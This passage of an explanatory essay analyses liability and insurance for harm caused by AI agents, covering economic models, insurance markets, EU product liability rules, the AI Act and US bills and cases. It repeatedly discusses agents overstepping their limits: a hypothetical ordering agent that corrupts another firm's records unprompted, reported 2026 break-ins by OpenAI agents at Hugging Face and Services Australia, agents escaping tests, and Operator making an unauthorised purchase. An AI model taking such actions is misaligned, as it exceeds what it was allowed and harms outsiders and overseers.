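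In an extension where every user is sophisticated and can become more attentive at a cost, the best rule makes the user liable for all the harm. Full liability gives the user more reason to be attentive and leads them to pay more for a safer system.

The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers can see. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that users know how autonomous the system is, so a developer can charge for improvements. De Chiara and colleagues assume that reliability is hidden, and find that holding the expert liable would be fully efficient if reliability were public. Publishing trustworthy test results would therefore strengthen the case for deployer or user liability. The case for making developers pay is stronger as long as deployers learn about new abilities from accidents.

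Neither model closely matches the ordering agent. In both, a person makes the decision that causes the harm, whereas the ordering agent corrupted the wholesaler's records without anyone approving it. The retailer couldn't check the action because it didn't know about it.

### Ability to prevent and ability to pay

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) proposes a test for dividing liability among the companies that design, supply and use an agent. Liability would depend on how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. Relevant facts include access to safety tests, the power to change the agent's design or operation, and technical and financial resources.

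Kolt prefers this to a test based on blame, under which companies could excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Ordinary agency law, which governs people who act for others, could make the problem worse because it often ties liability to control and so discourages supervision.

The two parts of Kolt's test can point to different companies. In the ordering-agent case, the deployer can prevent the harm more cheaply, but the developer may have more money. The law could let the wholesaler recover from either company, then require the careless one to reimburse the other if it can afford to.

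Kolt also raises two problems with negligence. Courts usually limit negligence liability to foreseeable harm, which may exclude too much harm when an agent's behaviour is hard to predict. And if the law expects more care from specialised agents than from general ones, large developers may avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

### Could contracts replace tort?

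Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, wants contracts to do much of what tort law does now. He expects American courts to increasingly apply tort law to AI, even if legislators do nothing, and fears that this will slow innovation. Under his proposal, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The terms would reflect the estimated risk, so a developer might offer a florist a generous indemnity and a hospital a much smaller one. The contract could also provide compensation for third parties. In return, the law would shield AI companies from tort claims.

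Ball argues that agreed terms would be more predictable than lawsuits, in which a few lucky claimants win large sums. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. He does not think the system could handle catastrophes on its own, but he doubts that liability does much to make companies prepare for them.

Readers who commented on the essay objected that it skipped the hardest question, what a careless developer owes an injured stranger. One argued that leaving the loss with the victim is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, because the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily. The high cost of lawsuits burdens victims too, so this reader preferred to make lawsuits cheaper. Another would let contracts handle harm to users, but wanted developers to pay when a system injures a third party in a way the user could not have foreseen.

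Ball replied that contracts can help with some harm to third parties and questioned whether harm to complete bystanders was that urgent. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened that reply, because Hugging Face and Services Australia had no part in the work OpenAI's agents were doing.

Contracts could protect outsiders under Ball's proposal if the law set high enough minimum terms. If the law shielded both companies and their contract gave the wholesaler nothing, neither company would gain by taking precautions, and outsiders would bear the full loss of $400,000 a year. If the law required the companies to promise outsiders $2 million per accident, half the wholesaler's loss, restricting permissions would be worthwhile because it would save them $100,000, but testing would again cost more than it saved. Both precautions would be worth their cost only if the companies had to promise nearly the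 full $4 million.

A minimum term of that size would be strict liability in another form. It could still help the wholesaler, which would not have to prove that anyone was careless and might be able to claim through a quick automated procedure. The companies could then divide the cost by contract, as Ball wants, without leaving it with someone who never signed the contract.

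## When the responsible party cannot pay

If a court orders the deployer to pay the wholesaler $4 million, but the deployer has only $1 million and no insurance, the wholesaler bears at least $3 million of the loss itself. A party that cannot pay in full what it legally owes is called *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that being judgment-proof also leads companies to take too little care before any accident. The deployer can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so it treats a liability of $4 million the same as one of $1 million.

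Suppose the developer has tested the update. Restricting the agent's permissions would then cost the deployer $50,000 a year and reduce the chance of the $4 million loss from 6% to 2%, preventing $160,000 of expected harm. But the deployer can pay only $1 million, so three quarters of the loss would fall on somebody else. Under strict liability, the restriction would save the deployer only 4% of $1 million, or $40,000. That is less than the restriction costs, so the deployer leaves the permissions as they are.

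A negligence rule works better when the responsible party cannot pay. A deployer that takes proper care by restricting permissions owes nothing, so it avoids its whole expected payment of $60,000 (6% of $1 million).

| Deployer's assets | Yearly saving from restricting permissions, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $60,000 |
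| $2 million | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| $4 million | $160,000 | $240,000 |

The deployer restricts permissions if doing so reduces its expected liability by more than $50,000. A deployer with $1 million in assets restricts them under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with $500,000 does not restrict them under either rule.

Judgment-proof companies also run too many risky systems. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $150,000 a year and, if no one takes precautions, causes $400,000 a year in expected harm. A strictly liable deployer that could pay for the harm would withdraw the agent. A deployer with $1 million in assets expects to pay only $100,000 a year, so it keeps the agent running. Larger companies can limit what they pay in the same way by running an agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

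### Weak indemnities and strong developers

Suppose the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer against all claims over the agent, and a wholesaler sues the developer and wins $4 million. If the deployer can pay only $1 million, the developer must bear at least $3 million itself, and more if other creditors also have claims on the deployer. The indemnity can also increase the risk if the developer feels protected and skips its tests. A company that relies on an indemnity should therefore ask for proof of insurance or a bank guarantee.

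One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party that has money and some control over the injurer. If the developer had to pay whatever the deployer could not, it would expect to pay $180,000 a year if the deployer left permissions open and $60,000 if the deployer restricted them. Restricting permissions costs $50,000 and would save the developer $120,000, so the developer would require the restriction in the licence or pay for it.

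The developer would also choose its customers differently. A deployer with $4 million in assets adds nothing to the developer's expected payments. A start-up with no assets adds $80,000 a year even if it restricts permissions, so the developer loses money if the start-up pays only $60,000 for access. The developer would therefore raise the price, ask for insurance, offer a model that can't operate websites, or refuse to serve the start-up.

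Some of this selection is desirable, because an agent that does more harm than good should not run. But a developer with thousands of small customers can't easily tell which agents are worth their risk, and it may refuse every company below a certain size. The remedy also depends on the control that Shavell mentions, which a developer lacks if it publishes its model for anyone to download, because it can then neither inspect a deployer's permissions nor withdraw access.

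### What insurance changes

Insurance gives the wholesaler someone who can pay, and it can also restore the deployer's incentive to take care. If the premium equals the expected loss, $4 million of cover costs $240,000 a year with open permissions and $80,000 with restricted ones. If the insurer checks the settings, the deployer can save $160,000 in premiums by spending $50,000 to restrict permissions. The insurer can also refuse to pay claims unless the permissions were restricted.

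If the insurer can't see how careful the deployer is, it charges the same premium either way, and the deployer has no reason to spend the $50,000 on restricting permissions. A deployer with $2 million would have restricted them without insurance, so in that case the cover makes an accident more likely. Insurers, like courts, can check permission settings more easily than the quality of testing.

The less a company can pay towards the harm it might cause, the less reason it has to buy liability insurance. If a deployer with $1 million in assets bought a $4 million policy, three quarters of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. In Shavell's model, a company whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause buys no insurance unless it is risk-averse, and even a risk-averse company buys none if its assets are low enough.

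### What insurers covered in late 2026

Insurers can exclude a risk they can't estimate. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies as *silent coverage*, meaning that insurers have neither priced nor excluded it. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. Trout works for a company that arranges AI insurance and so has an interest in the market growing.

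Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which almost half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. Trout and colleagues accept that this may be necessary, but warn that it reduces businesses' cover just as their need for it is growing. A company that renews its general liability policy may therefore lose cover for AI losses that it did not know it had.

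Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a market divided by type of failure. Munich Re concentrates on models that perform worse than promised, Armilla on false output and wider AI liability, Apollo ibott on autonomous systems, and Coalition on deepfakes. A deployer may need several of these policies and could still lack cover for an agent that corrupts a stranger's orders.

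Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording after agents escaped from tests. QBE still pays if an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the harder cases have "no conventional attacker" and possibly no unauthorised use of a login. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat that as a cyber event.

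In the ordering-agent case, the wholesaler could be better placed than the deployer to claim on insurance. From the wholesaler's side, an intruder got past an access restriction and damaged data, which fits a normal cyber policy. The deployer's insurer could reply that nobody attacked the deployer and that the agent used tools the deployer had given it.

In early October 2026, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. According to 金融界's summary of the report, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had led insurers and their lawyers to examine whether they would have to pay. Insurance executives also expected lawsuits against the heads of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Directors' and officers' insurance,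 which covers claims against managers personally, might then have to pay. These claims are expected, and the report gives no total for claims paid. Shareholders often bring the suits against directors, so a payout would not necessarily reach anyone outside the company whom an agent had harmed.

The largest developers cannot buy as much cover as they might need. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned in its share-offering document of 26 October 2026 that a severe AI incident could do more harm than all insurers together could afford or know how to cover. Sellers (2026),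 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover, as well as indemnities with no cap. Even without a cap, those indemnities are limited by what the company can pay.

### Pricing a risk that changes with each update

Suppose an insurer charges the deployer $80,000 for the year because the deployer restricts permissions and the developer has tested its model. Halfway through the year, the developer installs an update without testing it, and the yearly chance of the loss rises from 2% to 5%. The expected loss for the year is now $140,000, so the insurer has undercharged by $60,000.

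Trout and colleagues accept that insurers can't learn to price this risk by waiting for more claims. They cite evidence that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve agents that few companies still use. They want insurers to set prices by testing the current system instead, much as cyber insurers can learn from hiring people to attack a client's network.

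Insurance for AI agents already exists on a small scale. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026, after the agent passed a certification that included simulated attacks. The paper also proposes charging a premium for each use of a system, with a higher rate for work that is harder to check. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent does, where it works and which customers it could harm. An insurer could also tie its cover to a specific model version and set a new price after each update.

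Sceptics reasonably reply that a test can show how often an agent gets past an access restriction, but the insurer also needs to know what each failure will cost, and it has few past claims from which to estimate that. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that most AI policies are narrow, and that many of the risks they cover may already fall under older policies. AI exclusions can also be hard to apply, because it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in an attack.

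EconoFact compares AI with cyber risk, which also changed quickly and left insurers short of data. Cyber insurance still grew as incidents accumulated, and Munich Re estimates that the global market was worth almost $15 billion in 2025. The comparison is only moderately encouraging, because AI is more complex and changes faster. An insurer can accept a rough price for covering a single agent with narrow permissions, because it can limit its payout and charge extra for uncertainty.

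Losses that happen together are a more serious obstacle. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $4 million loss. It expects to pay $80 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay more than $140 million in fewer than one year in 1,000. If one faulty update would cause all the accidents at once, the insurer has a 2% chance each year of owing $4 billion. The expected loss is still $80 million a year, so premiums set to match it would take 50 years to add up to $4 billion.

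AI is closer to the second situation than most insured risks are, since three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude accumulated losses that cannot yet be insured, such as those from failures at a model's supplier. Insurers have good reason to do this, but the exclusion could defeat the deployer's claim in the ordering-agent case, because the developer's update gave the agent its new ability. A deployer should look for a narrower exclusion that applies only if the same fault harms many policyholders.

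### Compulsory cover, minimum capital, funds and the state

Governments can require companies to have money ready, or provide it in some other way. The table applies several such rules to the strictly liable deployer with $1 million, again assuming the developer has tested the update.

| Rule | Does the deployer restrict permissions? | What the wholesaler can recover |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No | $1 million |
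| Compulsory $4 million cover, insurer checks permissions | Yes | $4 million |
| Compulsory $4 million cover, insurer doesn't check | No | $4 million |
| Minimum assets of $1.5 million | Yes, if it raises the money | $1.5 million |
| Fund or state pays what the deployer can't | No | $4 million |

**Compulsory cover** has the best result in the table, but it works only if insurers will sell it. If they exclude AI agents, a duty to insure amounts to a ban on those agents. The duty can also shut out useful companies that can't afford the premium before their agent has earned anything. For this reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best required amount may be less than the full harm.

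Minimum capital requirements don't depend on insurers, and a company with its own money at stake still has a reason to be careful. In the table, any requirement above $1.25 million makes the deployer restrict permissions. But the wholesaler still loses most of its $4 million, and the rule excludes companies that could pay for their *expected* harm. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that causes $100,000 of expected harm but could cause losses of several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000. Capital rules also need to stop owners from withdrawing the money before a claim arrives.

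An industry fund spreads the loss among companies that run similar systems. Some American states have such funds for people injured by uninsured drivers. If 1,000 deployers share all losses equally, a deployer that leaves its permissions open adds $160,000 of expected losses to the fund and pays only $160 of them. The fund therefore needs to charge careless members more, or reclaim money from them after an accident. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models, who understand one another's risks better than an outside insurer does. But these developers compete with one another and may not want to share their test results.

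A fund can compensate people without anyone having to prove fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares such *no-fault* schemes with ordinary liability and with immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits. In one of its examples, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Nobody would sue over that amount, so a quick payment from a fund is more useful than a right to sue. For a $4 million loss, immunity would remove the financial pressure on both companies, and an audit would have to be very good to replace that pressure.

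State backing is meant for losses that no company or insurer can cover. The United States has had such a scheme for nuclear accidents since 1957, under the Price-Anderson Act. Each large reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses.

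The scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Roughly 95 American reactors share the second layer, so a $10 billion pool would need about $105 million from each. If only five AI developers shared it, each would owe $2 billion. Losses above the cap also have no effect on a company's decisions, just as losses beyond its assets have no effect on a judgment-proof company's. If the company couldn't have paid those losses anyway, the cap removes little incentive to prevent them, and victims gain from the pool.

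Nuclear operators also need a licence and must follow detailed safety rules, which reduce risk regardless of how much the operator can pay. As Shavell notes, such rules work only as well as the regulator can design them, and they don't make a company pay for the harm that remains. A state that backs AI developers would need to charge them separately for that harm, with a lower fee for models that do well in independent tests.

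Trout and colleagues want governments to arrange help before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that if insurers reacted the same way to an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, it could cost the economy several trillion dollars. The estimate depends on how many insurers withdrew, but the case for planning ahead doesn't rest on a precise figure. A government that waits until after an accident to offer help can no longer charge the developer for the risk or require it to test the model.

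## The law on AI harm at the end of 2026

Insurance pays an outsider only if somebody owes them compensation. At the end of 2026, that depends on where the harm happens, who suffers it and what kind of loss it is. The European Union has new rules on defective products that expressly cover AI, while the United States mostly applies older state law.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, adopted in 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text means the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. The old rules still cover earlier products.

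The new directive treats software as a product, which lawyers had long disputed, whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

Information is not a product, which may leave a gap for AI systems that only give advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. An injured user would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. The new rules do not yet apply, so no court can have settled this question under them.

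A *manufacturer* is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Suppose a deployer sells a household agent under its own brand, running on a developer's model, and the agent deletes a family's photographs. The deployer is the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the family can claim its whole loss from either company. Whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the deployer let the agent delete files without asking. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

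Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the family, and member states may not cap that amount by law. The companies can still divide the loss between themselves. The directive also lets a deployer agree not to reclaim money from a small software company whose component fails. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

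### Updates and systems that keep learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after it goes on sale. According to the EU directive's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour", and listing every conceivable side effect does not make a dangerous product safe. A developer that discloses a risky ability may therefore improve its position against the deployer, but not necessarily against the family.

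Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is of little use to AI companies, because it does not cover defects in software or updates that are still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs its model over the internet always has control. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a safety update can be liable for harm the update would have prevented. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person carelessly failed to install an update.

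The law treats a substantially modified product as a new product. Unless product-safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is *substantial* if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases the existing one. An update that lets an ordering agent operate outside websites would probably qualify. Continuous learning can also substantially modify a product, even without an update.

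A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period in which people can normally claim. It would probably also bring a system first sold in November 2026 under the new directive. A deployer that makes such a change outside the developer's control, for instance by retraining a model it has downloaded, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. It is not liable if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not change.

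Manufacturers also keep the *development risk* defence, which frees them from liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. Knowledge that emerges after launch also counts while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A developer would therefore struggle to use the defence if researchers had exposed the problem a year after launch and the model was still running.

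States may depart from this defence within limits. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that had chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law already did.

### Proving a claim against an AI company

The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. If they show that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present evidence, such as millions of lines of logs, in a form that others can understand.

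Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, courts must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

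The most useful presumption for AI applies when proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the harm. The family with the deleted photographs might show from the logs that the agent deleted the files without being asked, and would not have to explain how the model works. The deployer could rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that a family member gave the command.

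What counts as "excessively" difficult may vary by country. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, although the directive does not expressly allow states to change this threshold. Courts may have to decide whether that wording is valid.

### Losses the directive does not cover

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

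| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life | Yes |
| A machine used only for business | No |
| Private photographs that cost money to restore | Yes |
| Files used for work, even if only partly | No |
| Lost money without any injury or damage of a covered kind | No |

The wholesaler in the ordering-agent case would therefore probably get nothing under the directive. If it is a company, it has no right to claim. If it is a sole trader, its corrupted orders are still business data, and the lost sales either result from that damage or are purely financial. The generous rules on updates and proof make no difference, because the claim fails before a court reaches them.

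Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. This limit also affects bank customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's terms, which leave customers with the losses their AI agents cause.

The directive leaves other national claims intact, so the wholesaler can still sue for carelessness. Its chances of success would vary between EU countries. French law broadly requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and the damage can include financial loss. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property. In both countries the wholesaler would normally have to prove fault and could not rely on the directive to do so.

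### Which countries have passed the new rules

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, twelve other states had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October (coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the government published it on the 27th. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Italy's draft was still in committee hearings on 16 September, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026). At least four states had therefore finished, and others may have during the autumn.

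In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of the national law allows. The injured person may also be able to sue the state for the delay, but that is a slow way to recover a small loss, such as the value of some photographs.

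Italy is also preparing a separate decree on harm caused by AI. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* reports that the draft would let victims claim directly from an insurer but would not make insurance compulsory. A direct claim helps if the liable company is insolvent, but only if the company had bought a policy.

### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build, sell and use AI. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, who use a system in their work. The industry usually uses "deployer" more broadly. Under the Act, the company that builds the ordering agent is a provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

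| Company in the ordering-agent case | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | Provider of an AI system | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and check that the system complies before selling it |
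| Retailer | Deployer of an AI system | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs |

The heaviest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that orders stock is almost certainly not high-risk.

A company that uses a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. So does a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a retailer that adapted a general office agent to rank job applicants would become the provider of a recruitment system. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into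 a high-risk one, for example in a clause on permitted use.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. These terms cover part of what a careful deployer would negotiate anyway, but the Act does not specify who pays for a loss.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus has delayed them until December 2027. The delay also affects compensation, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules, and many of the relevant rules for AI will not apply for another year. The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, though fines for breaching them do not go to the people harmed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,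 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, explains that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, including with fines.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would not have made careful companies liable, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any type of loss that national law compensates. It might therefore have helped the wholesaler, though only in countries that already allow claims for such losses.

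The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed openly in the European Parliament about whether to bring the proposal back.

Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should answer for harm as the maker of an exploding phone charger would. She wants a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe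 needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap in how the law treats testing. Under the new product rules, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face also could not have claimed under these rules, because it is a company.

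Kokalari's argument works better for prevention than for compensation, because the AI Act may make accidents rarer but does not compensate the wholesaler when one happens. There is still a case for waiting, since nobody yet knows how courts will apply the new product rules, and a second law would make companies adapt again. The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right politician, among those who see gaps in the law.

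### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm caused by AI. An injured person usually sues under state law for negligence or for a defective product, and states differ on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

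Agency law makes a business responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. An AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it is not a person, so American courts tend to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. This prevents a retailer from disowning an order its AI system placed, but does not settle how the retailer, the deployer and the developer should share a loss.

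Here too, common-law courts would be reluctant to compensate the wholesaler for purely financial losses. The wholesaler might instead sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that allows some civil claims over unauthorised access to computers. Such claims generally require intentional access, and a court might doubt that a company intended something its agent did unprompted.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them strictly liable, and they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame one another. In the ordering-agent case, the developer could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could try to prove that it had tested the update properly.

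The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability.

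The RISE Act, introduced by Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish information about how a system works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for the advice, which is reasonable only if they can check it. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

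A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have made AI developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system. Broadly, liability would have applied where the same conduct by a human would have been wrongful and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The bill did not pass in that year's session.

Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In October 2026 it was still only an idea. Such a rule would apply to a few developers, most of which can afford large payments. It could leave out companies whose agents can't hack but do damage in other ways, such as ordering 10,000 units that nobody wanted.

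### Rulings on who must answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company that offered the chatbot had to pay. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. It said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

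Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and nobody sued the chatbot's developer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

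Moffatt's loss was purely financial, like much of the wholesaler's. The claim succeeded because a business owes its customers a duty to take care in what it tells them, and Moffatt had relied on the answer. The wholesaler could not use this argument because it had received no advice. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, protected a company that was an outsider. A business-information website had announced that the company, which was solvent, was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets, because the site's software had matched an official notice to the wrong company. The operator argued that the process was automatic. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software and had published the result as its own content. The company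 won an order against repeating the false statement and recovered part of its legal costs. The reasoning would help an outsider whose business an AI system falsely describes, but it would be less helpful to one whose records the system corrupts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a software supplier may be liable for decisions about its customers' job applicants, even though American discrimination law mainly targets employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after applying. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

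Judge Rita Lin let the main claims against Workday proceed in July 2024. She ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which only carries out the employer's choices. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

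On this reasoning, a supplier becomes more responsible as its system makes more of the decision, but the employer also remains liable. Lin relied on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so the ruling does not extend directly to a wholesaler's claim for corrupted orders. The ruling still gives suppliers of recruitment software a reason to test for bias, even if their contracts make the employer responsible for every hiring decision.
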